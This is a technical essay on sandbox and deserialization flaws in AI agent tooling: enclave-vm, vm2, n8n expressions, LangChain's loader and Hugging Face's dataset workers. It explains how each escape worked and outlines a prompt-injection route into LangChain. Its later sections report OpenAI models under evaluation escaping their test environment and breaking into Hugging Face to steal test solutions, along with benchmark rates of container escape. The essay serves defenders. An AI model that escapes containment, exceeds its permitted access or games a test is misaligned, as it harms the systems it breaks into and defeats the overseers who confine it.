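A container takes time to start, and programs inside it can exchange only bytes with the host. To avoid both limitations, some agent and workflow products run very small scripts inside their own process. A library then has to keep the script away from everything else in that process, which has proved difficult in JavaScript.

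### Why the scripts run inside the host process

The library enclave-vm runs JavaScript written by a language model. In one example from its documentation, reproduced in Socket's *enclave-vm*, a script gets user 123 from one tool and that user's orders from another, then returns the user's record with the number of orders. With ordinary tool calls, the harness would go through the agent loop twice and put the whole list of orders into the model's input. The script makes both calls in one step and returns the count instead of the list.

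Users of the workflow platform n8n connect services such as databases and email into workflows, and write short JavaScript expressions that n8n evaluates when a workflow runs. An expression might only pick the customer's email address out of an order. Starting a separate process for each one would be slow.

Both kinds of script need data and functions from the host, and a host that shares a process with a script can pass them without converting them. Patrik Simek, who created the widely used sandbox library vm2, wrote in *Discontinued*, the discussion thread about the project's closure, that in-process performance was a main aim from the start.

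Script sandboxes in agent software often use Node.js's vm module, which gives a script a separate global environment with its own variables and copies of JavaScript's built-in functions. The script can't refer to the host's variables by name, but it can use any host object it receives. *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (Vonblankenburg, 2023) calls the module "notoriously insecure".

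JavaScript objects contain links to other objects. A list, for example, inherits its sorting function from a shared object called its prototype. The prototype links to the constructor, the function that makes new lists, and the constructor's own links lead in a few steps to a built-in function that compiles text into runnable code. This is harmless in an ordinary program, which could use that function anyway. But the host and the sandbox have separate copies of the function. A host object's links lead to the host's copy, and code compiled by that copy runs with the host's access to files, networks and passwords.

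So even a host object with trivial contents can give a script a route to the host's whole environment. Suppose a tool fails because user 123 does not exist. The host could describe the failure in plain text:

```
{ "name": "NotFound", "message": "No user 123" }
```

A live error object would have the same name and message, plus the links. A programmer who printed both would see much the same output.

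### enclave-vm's host error

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22686* (2026), versions of enclave-vm before 2.7.0 gave a sandboxed script the host's own error object when a tool call failed. The object kept its links to the host's built-in functions, which a hostile script could follow to run any code in the host's Node.js environment. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22686 Detail* adds that an attacker could make a call fail on purpose. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.

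Error paths are easy to miss because programmers do not usually write them out. A programmer who passes a tool's result to a script has to decide what the result contains, but when a tool fails, JavaScript automatically creates an error object and passes it up through the program until some code catches it. Unless a programmer stops the error object at the boundary, it crosses into the sandbox even though no line of code visibly sends it. Tests are also more likely to cover successful tool calls than failed ones.

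The library's documentation for version 2.7.0 lists six layers of defence, four of which examine or rewrite the script before it runs. Those four could not inspect the host's error object, because it did not exist until the tool failed. The library also forbids scripts from referring by name to the standard error types or the function that compiles code, but a script could still reach them through the host's object.

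GitLab and NVD both list 2.7.0 as the fixed version, but neither describes what the fix changed. GitLab's page also gives two different ranges of affected versions, one ending before 2.6.0 and the other before 2.7.0. NVD's record supports the second.

A later record, OSV's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026), published on February 6, less than a month after the first, refers to existing "hardening of the error objects" that did not cover all the behaviour of Node's vm module. This suggests that the developers had already tried to clean the host's errors, probably as part of the first repair. But scripts could still obtain references to host objects and use them to get around the ban on compiling code. The check on a script's source also missed property names computed while the script ran. The developers fixed these problems in version 2.10.1.

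The versions affected by the second flaw included 2.7.0, even though its documentation reported that it passed all of more than 1,900 security tests and protected against known attacks on vm2 and similar libraries. Such tests can show that old attacks no longer work, but they provide little evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

The first flaw is officially classified as code injection (CWE-94), which describes the result. The cause was closer to representation confusion, since the host treated a live object as a description of a failure. OSV lists the second flaw only under endless loops (CWE-835), even though both flaws involved the same kind of object.

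### vm2's attempt to wrap everything

A more thorough approach wraps every object that crosses the boundary. Simek started vm2 in 2014 on this principle, using JavaScript proxies. A proxy is an object that stands in for another and intercepts each attempt to use it.

Let W(x) be the version of a host value x that vm2 gives to a script. If x is a plain value such as a number, W(x) is x itself. If x is an object, W(x) is a proxy for it. When the script reads a property p of the proxy, vm2 reads the real property from the host and wraps the result before returning it:

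W(x).p = W(x.p)

The script can then follow any number of links and reach only more proxies. Values passed from the script to the host must also be wrapped. If even one route returns x.p instead of W(x.p), the script gets a real host object, and no wrapper intercepts what the script does with it. The method therefore works only if vm2 covers every route by which JavaScript and Node can move an object between the sandbox and the host.

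Vonblankenburg counted more than 200,000 projects on GitHub that used vm2, and found no security advisories in its first eight years. It then received eight advisories within a year, almost all of them for escapes. Its documentation had claimed that it "is immune to all known methods of attacks", a line that still appears below the closure notice in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

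SeungHyun Lee, a researcher at the KAIST Hacking Lab in South Korea, reported the last of these problems in May 2023. vm2's main contributor, known as XmiliaH, said they could not be fixed "without changing the whole sandboxing strategy". XmiliaH explained that Node intercepts some of the calls a script makes, and the arguments of those calls never go through a proxy. In terms of the formula, Node had added routes that vm2 did not control. When a user asked why nobody had found these flaws in so many years, XmiliaH guessed that none of the people working on vm2 had looked into such cases. vm2's clean record may therefore have been due mainly to a lack of searching.

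The maintainers ended the project on July 11, 2023, according to *Warning*, a notice from Belgium's national cybersecurity centre (CCB). In his farewell message, Simek blamed "the growing complexity of Node" and described an escape that seemed too complicated to fix.

In late October 2025, Simek resumed work on vm2 with version 3.10, titled "Resurrection". heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* found no explanation for the change of mind. In January 2026 the developers fixed a sandbox escape with a severity score of 9.8. It involved promises, the objects JavaScript uses to represent results that will arrive later. Two kinds of promise could reach a script, and vm2 filtered what came through only one of them. A short fix added the missing filter.

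GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists more than 40 further advisories for 2026. They vary a lot in seriousness, and many apply only if the operator has chosen certain settings, but most fall into a few groups:

| What vm2 relied on | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Every host object reaches the script inside a safe wrapper | Some errors and promises still exposed real host objects |
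| A read-only wrapper makes a host module safe to share | The module's functions could still change the whole process |
| A module's name shows whether the operator has approved it | A similar name, or another name for the same module, could pass the check |
| A time limit covers everything the script does | The engine could run some of the script's code after the limited call had ended |

vm2 also mishandled JavaScript errors. Since 2022, an error has been able to carry a "cause", which may be another object. vm2 cleaned errors that contained groups of other errors, but it did not clean the cause, although the project's security notes described it as covered. After the developers fixed this, two more advisories reported ways around the fix.

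At least five of the advisories depend on features or behaviour specific to particular recent versions of Node. In one case, vm2 had not changed, but after a change inside V8 the engine no longer detected that vm2 had replaced a built-in function, and it took a shortcut that bypassed vm2's protection. This supports Simek's explanation from 2023, because each version of the platform adds escape routes that somebody has to find.

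The second row of the table shows a separate and perhaps more serious problem with wrapping. An operator can allow a script to use some of Node's modules, such as the one for encrypted connections. vm2 wraps the module so that the script cannot modify it. But a script that called one of the module's functions could change which certificate authorities the entire host process trusted. The wrapper worked as intended, but the function ran with the host's privileges. No improvement in how vm2 translates objects would fix this, because the problem is excess privilege.

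The number of advisories is not a fair measure of how insecure vm2 became, because a revived project with a known history attracts researchers and each advisory also records a repair. Still, on September 27 the threat-intelligence service OffSeq (2026) reported another critical flaw, in how vm2 decides which outside modules a script may load. After more than a decade, vm2's developers have not managed to wrap every object, though it may be possible in principle.

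### Separate engines and the maintainers' reply

The usual alternative is a V8 isolate, an instance of the engine with its own heap. An object in one isolate cannot link directly to an object in another, so a forgotten wrapper does not expose the host. To share data, the host has to copy it across or deliberately create a special reference. The library isolated-vm provides isolates to Node programs, and Simek recommended it when closing vm2. Running the script in a separate process isolates it further, because the operating system also keeps the two sides apart and can give the script fewer privileges.

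The maintainers of vm2 now largely accept this argument. Their current documentation warns that "New bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and that vm2 should not be anyone's only defence. For code from completely untrusted sources, they strongly recommend stronger isolation. They also list what the alternatives cost:

| Alternative | Speed | Drawbacks they name |
|---|---|---|
| isolated-vm | Fast | In maintenance mode, and needs manual updates of V8 |
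| Separate process or worker thread | Medium | Slower communication, and data must be serialized |
| Container or virtual machine | Slow | Start-up time and heavy use of resources |
| Managed cloud service | Variable | Network delay and dependence on another company |

Serializing data makes this option slower, but it also avoids the enclave-vm flaw, because an error converted to a data-only message loses its links.

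The maintainers think vm2 can still suit software that needs close integration with host objects, if the code comes from a relatively trusted source and the operator adds other security layers. Their examples are internal tools and plugins by vetted authors. One participant in the 2023 discussion already ran vm2 inside a separate child process and sent the results back as messages, so code that escaped only vm2 would still have been confined to the child process.

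Code from a language model is hard to treat as trusted. The developer may trust the company that trained the model, but the model may have just read a web page by someone else, and its next script may do what the page's author wanted. enclave-vm's documentation seems to reflect this risk. It recommends running "untrusted AI-generated code" in worker threads that exchange only JSON with the rest of the program, but worker threads are optional even though the library is made for running AI-generated code. A worker thread also stays within the host's process, so the documentation's phrase "OS-level isolation" overstates the separation.

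Many developers have stayed with vm2. Snyk, a security company, counts about 1.48 million downloads a week. That figure includes automatic installations by other software, so far fewer people must have chosen vm2 deliberately.

Isolates depend on the engine being correct, and V8 has a long record of exploited memory errors. Other engines have similar problems. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports two critical flaws in the compiler used by Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly outside browsers. Such flaws are probably harder for an attacker to exploit than a single unwrapped object. But an operator who relies on an unmaintained library with an old copy of V8 may lose much of that advantage.

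### n8n's check on property names

n8n checked scripts instead of wrapping objects. Its expressions ran in the host's process, and a filter tried to prevent them from using a short list of dangerous property names, including those that lead from an object to its prototype and constructor.

In December 2025, n8n's developers patched CVE-2025-68613, a flaw that let users who could edit workflows run code on the server. GCVE (2025) describes the cause as an execution context that was "not sufficiently isolated" from the underlying software. The patch added safeguards to the expression system, but on February 4, 2026, n8n announced that researchers had found a way around them (CVE-2026-25049). The Hacker News (2026) reports that n8n credited as many as ten people with the discovery. One of them, Fatih Çelik, had also found the first flaw and said that the two "could be considered the same vulnerability".

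The second flaw came from a false assumption about types. n8n's developers write in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that lets programmers declare each value's type. A compiler checks these declarations and then removes them, leaving ordinary JavaScript. In the function that checked property names, the input was declared as a string. Staicu (2026), in *CVE-2026-25049 Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE in n8n*, explains that the compiler can enforce this only for values present in the code it compiles. An attacker's expression arrives later, when the declaration no longer exists, and can supply a value of another type.

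Suppose a program forbids access to a property named "7", and its check uses a strict comparison, which treats the number 7 and the string "7" as different. JavaScript's property lookup, however, converts numbers to strings first, so both reach the same property.

| Value supplied | Is it on the forbidden list? | Property that the lookup would use |
|---|---|---|
| The string "7" | Yes, so the check refuses it | "7" |
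| The number 7 | No, so the check allows it | "7" |

The check and the lookup interpret the same value differently, as Chrome's message code and Windows did with the handle −2. Staicu calls the n8n flaw type confusion. It is a clear case in a memory-safe language, where there are very few public examples according to MITRE's catalogue. No memory error occurs, but the result can be equally serious. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, another of the credited researchers, said that anyone who can create a workflow can take over the server. An n8n server often stores passwords and access keys for the services it connects, including AI services.

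With the fix, n8n checks at runtime that the name is a string before comparing it with the list. The TypeScript declaration correctly stated what the programmers intended, but it may have made the mistake harder to notice, since a reviewer who reads "string" has little reason to ask what happens to other types. Staicu recommends testing such functions with values of the wrong type, even where the declared types appear to rule them out.

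vm2 had a similar problem with its operators' settings. Its developers wanted to refuse a dangerous combination in which one option was set to false. Their check missed the case where the operator left the option out, because JavaScript does not consider a missing value equal to false. A later version of the check accepted an empty list, because JavaScript classifies lists as objects and the check asked only for an object. In both cases the developers had tested for one form of a value and overlooked another.

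### From filtering to isolation

Corgea's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE*, which reproduces n8n's advisory, gives 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 as the first versions with the February repair. It also advises anyone who cannot update to allow only fully trusted users to edit workflows, and to restrict the server's privileges and network access. More flaws in the expression system followed:

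| Published | Flaw | Score | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | 9.9 | Isolation of expressions from the host |
| February 4, 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | 9.4 | A check that assumed names were strings |
| February 25, 2026 | GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr | 9.4 | Expression evaluation again |
| July 22, 2026 | CVE-2026-65591 | 8.9 | A filter for property names that an expression computes |
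| July 22, 2026 | GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh | 8.1 | The boundary of the new, isolated engine |

The first two scores do not show that the flaws were becoming less severe, because n8n moved to a newer version of the scoring system. OSV's *GHSA-vpcf-gvg4-6qwr* (2026) lists the third flaw at 9.9 under the old version and 9.4 under the new one.

CVE-2026-65591 was closely related to the February flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65591* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, a user who could edit workflows could again get past the filter and run code on the host. The engine with this filter was still the default. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1, seven months after the first flaw was traced to insufficient isolation.

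By then n8n had built a replacement that runs expressions in a V8 isolate, using isolated-vm. n8n's *Expression engine* states that the replacement is the server's default from version 2.35.0. It also says that the old engine runs expressions "without isolation" and that n8n plans to deprecate it. The workflow editor, which evaluates expressions in the user's browser for previews, still uses the old engine by default. n8n strongly recommends switching the editor to QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine that n8n runs as WebAssembly.

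The isolate still has to get workflow data from the host. Copying everything could be slow, so n8n's developers wrote a bridge that fetches only what an expression uses, as they explain in Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime*. If a workflow has a list of 10,000 orders and an expression reads the third, the bridge first sends the length of the list and then fetches that one order. This saves work, but the host has to answer requests from untrusted code while the expression is running.

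The last flaw in the table was in this engine. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) reports that an expression could use the engine's access to list elements to get a reference to one of the host's built-in objects, then alter a prototype that the main n8n process relied on. The advisory lists the consequence as denial of service, with no loss of confidential data, whereas the flaw in the old engine on the same day let an attacker run code on the host. A live host object had again crossed the boundary, but the isolate probably helped to limit the damage.

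## LangChain: user data restored as a program object

If a host converts an object to text before passing it on, the text has no links to the host's memory. But a program that reads the text may build a new object from it, and the text can determine what kind of object. In December 2025, a researcher reported a flaw of this sort in LangChain, an open-source framework for building AI agents.

### Why agents save objects

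A harness keeps the record of an agent's work in memory, so the record disappears if the program stops. LangChain's reasons for saving it include continuing a conversation, resuming after an interruption and recovering from a failure. Its LangGraph library saves a snapshot of the agent's state, called a checkpoint, at each step, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*. For example, if an agent is waiting for a person to approve a payment, the harness can shut down overnight and reload the checkpoint in the morning.

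A program's saved state usually includes objects as well as plain values. Each object belongs to a class, which defines what the object contains and can do. LangChain has separate classes for user messages and model messages. A JSON file can hold a message's text, but the program can't restore the original object unless the file also records its class. To restore the object, the loader looks up the class and calls its constructor, the function that builds a new object. A message's constructor may just store text, while the constructor for a connection to an online service may contact a server. Loading a file can therefore run code, and the file's contents help determine which code runs.

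### Python's pickle format

Python's built-in pickle format takes this idea further. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes a pickle as a series of instructions that a small virtual machine runs to rebuild an object. By default, the loader imports whatever functions and classes the file names. To restore a date, the loader might call a date-building function with the numbers 2026, 12 and 5. A hostile file can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands.

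Kerr and Warsaw warn in *pickle*, the format's official manual, that pickle "is not secure" and advise, "Only unpickle data you trust." They suggest JSON for untrusted data because loading it does not in itself let an attacker run code. A program that has to use pickle can sign its files with a secret key and check the signature before loading to detect tampering. It can also restrict the loader to approved classes and functions.

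Writing that list by hand is tedious, so *PickleBall* (2025) generates it. The tool analyses a machine learning library's source code to find which functions a particular class of model needs, then blocks all others during loading. Pickle is still commonly used to share models despite the warnings. Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, uses several scanners to look for malicious pickles.

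LangChain already followed two of the manual's suggestions. Its saved objects were in JSON, and its loader created only classes from approved packages.

### The key that LangChain did not escape

LangChain saves an object as a dictionary (a set of name/value pairs) marked by the reserved key "lc". But an ordinary dictionary, such as the metadata attached to a model's response, can contain a key with the same name. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces LangChain's advisory, the saving functions did not escape such dictionaries, so the loader treated them as LangChain objects. The key is an in-band marker, so it needs escaping when it appears in ordinary data, just as a quotation mark inside a JSON string needs a backslash.

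Let S(x) be the saved form of x and L the loading function. Loading should restore whatever the program saved:

L(S(x)) = x

Now take an object o and an ordinary dictionary d that has the same contents as o's saved form. LangChain wrote d unchanged, so

S(d) = S(o)

The loader received identical text in both cases and returned o. No change to the loader alone could have restored both correctly, because the text no longer distinguished them.

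This may explain why the mistake was hard to find. The researcher, from the security company Cyata, had been examining the loader, where deserialization flaws usually are. Cyata (2025) describes the bug as "the absence of code" in the saving function, and says it went unnoticed for two and a half years. LangChain paid $4,000 for the report. The framework had about 98 million downloads in the preceding month, but LangChain's largest previous reward was $125, so outside researchers had little financial reason to look.

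The advisory considers responses from language models the most common route for an attack:

1. An agent reads a document containing text that someone wrote to manipulate the model.
2. The text influences the model's response, including a metadata field that LangChain keeps beside the answer.
3. A feature such as event streaming or logging saves the response, with the metadata as an ordinary dictionary.
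4. LangChain reloads the response, finds the reserved key in the metadata and creates an object.

The attacker does not need access to the saved file. Signing the file would not have helped, because the application wrote it and would have signed it.

### What an attacker could do

The advisory describes two main effects. The first is the exposure of secrets held in environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often keep access keys there. When LangChain saves an object, it records a reference to the key instead of the key itself, and the loader can later replace the reference with the real key. The flaw allowed ordinary data to contain such a reference too. The loader would fill it in, and the key could leak if the application later showed the result to the attacker.

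The second effect is that an attacker can create objects from approved LangChain packages and choose their settings. According to Cyata, most classes in these packages have harmless constructors, but some constructors make network calls or use files.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* goes further, saying the flaw lets remote attackers run arbitrary code, but Cyata's researcher found no way to do this through loading alone. One of the permitted classes could hold a Jinja2 template, which is text with placeholders that can also contain code, but the code would run only if the application later filled in the template.

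An application was vulnerable only if it used one of 12 affected features or patterns. These included an older version of event streaming (the newer version was safe), message history, some caches, and any code that saved untrusted data and loaded it again. Red Hat and the official record score the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 8.2. The scores differ only in whether the damage is considered to extend beyond the vulnerable software.

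### What the patch changed

GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions of langchain-core, the package that contained the flaw. The patch made four changes:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary dictionary with the reserved key | Saved unchanged | Saved inside a wrapper that marks it as data |
| Classes the loader can create | Serializable classes from approved packages | By default, only a list of core classes |
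| Secrets from environment variables | Loaded by default | Not loaded unless the developer turns this on |
| Jinja2 templates | Allowed | Blocked by default |

The wrapper fixes the confusion by giving d and o different saved forms. When the loader finds a wrapper, it removes it and returns the contents as an ordinary dictionary. According to LangChain's *load*, an attacker gains nothing by including a wrapper in the original data, because the loader still returns ordinary dictionaries.

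The changed defaults limit the damage if another object gets through. Some developers have to list their own classes or turn features back on, but most applications should work without changes, according to the advisory. LangChain's JavaScript version had a very similar flaw, CVE-2025-68665. GCVE's *GHSA-r399-636x-v7f6* describes the same wrapper and change to secrets, along with a limit on how deeply saved data can be nested, to prevent crashes.

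The first repair was incomplete. In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reported a second flaw, CVE-2026-44843, with a score of 8.2. Some older features set the loader to accept every class on LangChain's full list, which overrode the safer default. A mistake in how LangChain recognised references to secrets also left some dictionaries unwrapped. An attacker could use the flaw to insert false messages into an agent's saved history, including system messages, which normally contain the developer's instructions. LangChain fixed these problems in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 and decided to deprecate the older features.

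LangChain's advice on the default list also became stricter. Its earlier warning to load only trusted data applied mainly to developers who had broadened the list. The current documentation calls the default list "unsafe with untrusted manifests" (saved descriptions of objects) and recommends allowing only chat messages or a short list of named classes. The default list is unsafe because it controls which classes the loader creates but not the settings it gives them. For example, a saved connection to a language model can include a server address, and if an attacker chose that address, the application will send its requests there. LangChain considers this expected behaviour because the loader is correctly restoring a configuration. However, a code example on the same page still labels the default list "recommended".

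### A failure in the harness

In CVE-2025-68664, the loader creates the object in the harness, or in another part of the application with similar privileges, so an attacker does not have to escape an operating-system sandbox such as a container or exploit the kernel. If the agent's commands run in a separate virtual machine, the attack can succeed even while that machine's isolation holds.

It still matters for containment because the harness usually holds the passwords and network access that the sandbox is meant to withhold. An attacker who gets the harness to load a key for an email service or a database may be able to use that service or database directly, without controlling the sandbox. Putting the harness in a container too would protect other files on the machine, but not the keys, because they would be in the container with it.

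Saving the data can also delay the attack's effects and move them to another process. A response that one process saves today may be loaded next week by a process with different privileges, such as a log review tool. A developer who checks only what enters the harness during a conversation could easily miss this second boundary, where saved data is loaded.

### Comparing the repairs

How much each repair helps depends on whether an attacker can only influence the data an application saves or can also rewrite the saved file.

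| Repair | Attacker influences a value before saving | Attacker rewrites the saved file |
|---|---|---|
| Escape the marker | Effective if every path does it | No protection |
| Keep type information in a separate channel | Effective | No protection if the attacker can change that channel too |
| Permit a fixed list of classes | Limits the objects | Limits the objects |
| Use a format that can't express objects | Prevents object creation | Prevents object creation, but values can still change |
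| Sign the file | No protection | Detects the change |

Escaping changes an existing format the least, which probably explains why LangChain chose it. Like vm2's wrappers around JavaScript objects, it can be defeated through a single path that the programmers overlook.

LangGraph's checkpoints use a separate channel for type information. LangChain's *jsonplus* describes a serializer that stores each piece of data as a type label paired with bytes. The bytes are normally in MessagePack, a binary format in which each value starts with a code for its type. Dictionaries and application-specific objects have different codes, so a dictionary remains a dictionary whatever keys it contains. This would have prevented the confusion in CVE-2025-68664.

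It does not protect against someone who can rewrite the stored bytes, since they can change the type codes too. LangGraph had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-28277, which could let an attacker with write access to the checkpoint database run code in the application. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives it a moderate score of 6.8, notes that such access would usually already be a serious incident, and reports no known attacks.

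A fixed list helps in both situations, but only if the loader enforces it. By default, LangGraph logs a warning about an unlisted type and then loads it anyway, as LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* explains. Developers can block such types by turning on a strict mode with an environment variable. *Serialization & Deserialization*, from Apache Burr, another agent framework, warns that one of Burr's loaders takes a module's name from the saved data, and advises developers to supply a list of permitted modules.

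A format that can't express objects gives the strongest protection against this kind of flaw. Choosing JSON is not enough, because a program can add its own rule for turning some dictionaries into objects, as LangChain did. LangGraph did something similar. In November 2025 its developers fixed a flaw that let JSON checkpoints run code (CVE-2025-64439), partly by introducing a list of approved classes, according to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) then reported another way that altered JSON checkpoints could create unexpected objects (CVE-2026-48775). The fix in version 4.1.1 narrowed what the loader could rebuild, so a few checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as plain dictionaries. Applications that relied on the old behaviour may have trouble resuming them.

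With a data-only message, the application's own code decides what to build. It might read a text field, confirm that the value is a string, and create a user message from it. No key or class name in the data can change that decision. Programmers have to write this conversion for each type they save, which takes only a few lines for chat messages but could be a lot of work for an agent with complicated state. LangChain's May 2026 advisory supports this approach, saying that applications that reduce incoming requests to plain text or another fixed structure are unlikely to be exposed to that flaw.

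## Hugging Face's dataset pipeline: data files that acted as instructions

Hugging Face reads files from strangers, because members of the public can publish datasets on its website, whereas LangChain's loader read files that the application had saved itself. In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's production systems by using two flaws in how it processes those public datasets.

### Why a preview needs a complicated reader

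Someone choosing a dataset usually wants to see its column names and a few rows first. The full dataset may be hundreds of gigabytes, in a format that a web browser can't display. Hugging Face therefore runs servers, called workers, that open uploaded datasets, extract some rows for a preview and convert the data to a more convenient form.

The workers must read the formats researchers use, many of which hold more than rows of values. A file may refer to other files or include settings for assembling the data from thousands of pieces. Some datasets come with their own loading program. These features are useful to scientists working with their own data and software on a personal computer. On a public platform, however, a stranger supplies the file, and the software that reads it runs on the company's machine with the company's privileges.

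If Hugging Face accepted only simple tables, researchers would have to convert all their data before uploading it, and some scientific data doesn't fit well into a table.

### Two flaws in one loader

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, a malicious dataset ran code on a worker through both a dataset loader that could run code supplied from outside and a configuration field that the pipeline evaluated as a template. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that OpenAI models under evaluation had left their test environment and carried out the intrusion.

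Hugging Face corrected part of this account on July 27 in a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reproduces the report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. In the corrected account, both flaws were in the same loader, but the first disclosed files and did not run code. OpenAI's technical report matches this version, so it is probably more accurate than the earlier one.

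The first flaw involved HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can contain its measurements or name another file that holds them. A laboratory with 40 large recordings can leave them in place and add one small file describing them all. But the names in that file refer to the recordings only on the laboratory's computer. When a Hugging Face worker opened such a file, it looked up the names among its own files and returned what it found, including passwords and access tokens. This is the same problem as a path that refers to one file inside a container and a different one on the host.

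The second flaw involved a Jinja2 template, which can contain code as well as placeholders. In a dataset's configuration, a template such as "part-N.csv", with N running from 1 to 1,000, can replace a list of a thousand file names. The configuration field looked like a description of the data, but the loader treated it as a program written by whoever published the dataset.

The template flaw is the clearer case of representation confusion. Arguably, the HDF5 reader made no mistake, because it followed the reference as the format requires, and the real error was keeping secrets on a machine that opens strangers' files. But it also seems fair to call this representation confusion, because the reference had a different meaning on the worker. The difference mattered because of what the worker could read.

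### Dates, effects and repairs

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, which run from early on July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13, so the earlier actions were presumably preparation.

According to OpenAI, the models ran code on 41 dataset workers, gained full control of at least one production server, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster, a group of servers that run containers together. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The models accessed only five datasets of customer content, whose names appear related to the test they were taking. Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the models were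 trying to steal the test's solutions.

Hugging Face closed both routes into the loader, though it did not specify in its first disclosure whether it had removed the features, restricted them or moved them somewhere safer. Most of the other repairs limit what an intruder could do after getting in. The company rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. The last change suggests the response over that weekend was slower than the company wanted.

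Confusion about meaning also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own servers.

### Strong agents or an old weakness

OpenAI concluded that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths" in real systems without access to their source code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the attack "very sophisticated". In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a specialist in Linux containers finds it unsurprising that an attacker can combine several flaws, but much more surprising that agents are already so good at finding the combinations.

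The pace supports this view. Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions from a period of about 108 hours, or nearly three a minute, and there may have been more. But OpenAI's remark about source code needs a qualification, because the HDF5 flaw gave the models the worker's own source code for part of the intrusion. The models also used passwords and tokens that users had left exposed on the internet.

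There is also a good case that the weakness was old and that any competent attacker could have used it. Programmers have known for years that a template from an untrusted source can run code, and LangChain had blocked Jinja2 templates by default seven months earlier. The security company Elastic said that its standard detection rules already check for the kinds of behaviour seen in the intrusion, although it sells those rules and has an interest in saying so. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar calls the incident more of a "containment story" than a story about the attacker. He argues that security practices three decades old still determine the outcome.

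These readings are compatible. The flaws were of a familiar kind, but someone still had to find them in this pipeline, and there is no public record of anyone doing so before. Software has often been protected mainly because few people examined it closely, as vm2 probably was in its first eight years. If agents can search everywhere with little effort, that protection disappears, and an old weakness becomes more dangerous even if finding it takes no special skill.

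The incident can't show how often such attempts succeed. OpenAI reports that its models tried other attacks that failed, but gives no overall success rate. No one has published a comparison with human attackers on the same systems.

### Measured success at escaping containers

Controlled tests can measure a success rate. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

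The benchmark has 18 tasks. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software and settings that run a single container, and six the kernel. In each task the researchers put a known weakness into the system, gave the model a command line inside a container and told it to escape, without telling it what the weakness was. The model succeeded if it read a secret text from a file outside the container. For safety, the container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container was still in a sandbox.

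The researchers ran each model five times on each task. At first they allowed 2.5 million tokens per run (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million:

| Model | Token limit | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
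| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |

The last four figures follow from the number of failures the researchers report, assuming 90 runs for each model. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, so the benchmark can no longer show much difference between the strongest models. In all 14 of its failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work.

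In the first round, no model solved any task in the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Part of the later improvement may come from a token limit 40 times higher, since the researchers found that models succeed more often when they are allowed to produce more text. Many of the original runs cost only about a dollar.

The easiest tasks, which a security professional could solve in less than half an hour, were mostly misconfigurations of the kind developers make when they build agents in a hurry. Large models escaped from these easily. While building the benchmark, the researchers also found that models had escaped by four unintended routes, some of which came from mistakes in the test set-up.

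These rates don't predict how often an agent would escape in practice, because the researchers planted every weakness, told the models to escape and had nobody watching for attacks. They also left out flaws in applications, such as unsafe deserialization, because those depend on which programs an operator has installed. The flaws in LangChain and in Hugging Face's loader are application flaws, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well agents find representation confusion in the software around a sandbox.

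Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default, and cite British government guidance to use at least a virtual machine. But in August 2026, Dinaburg reported for the security company Trail of Bits that an OpenAI model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine too (*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*).

### Incidents where the network was left open

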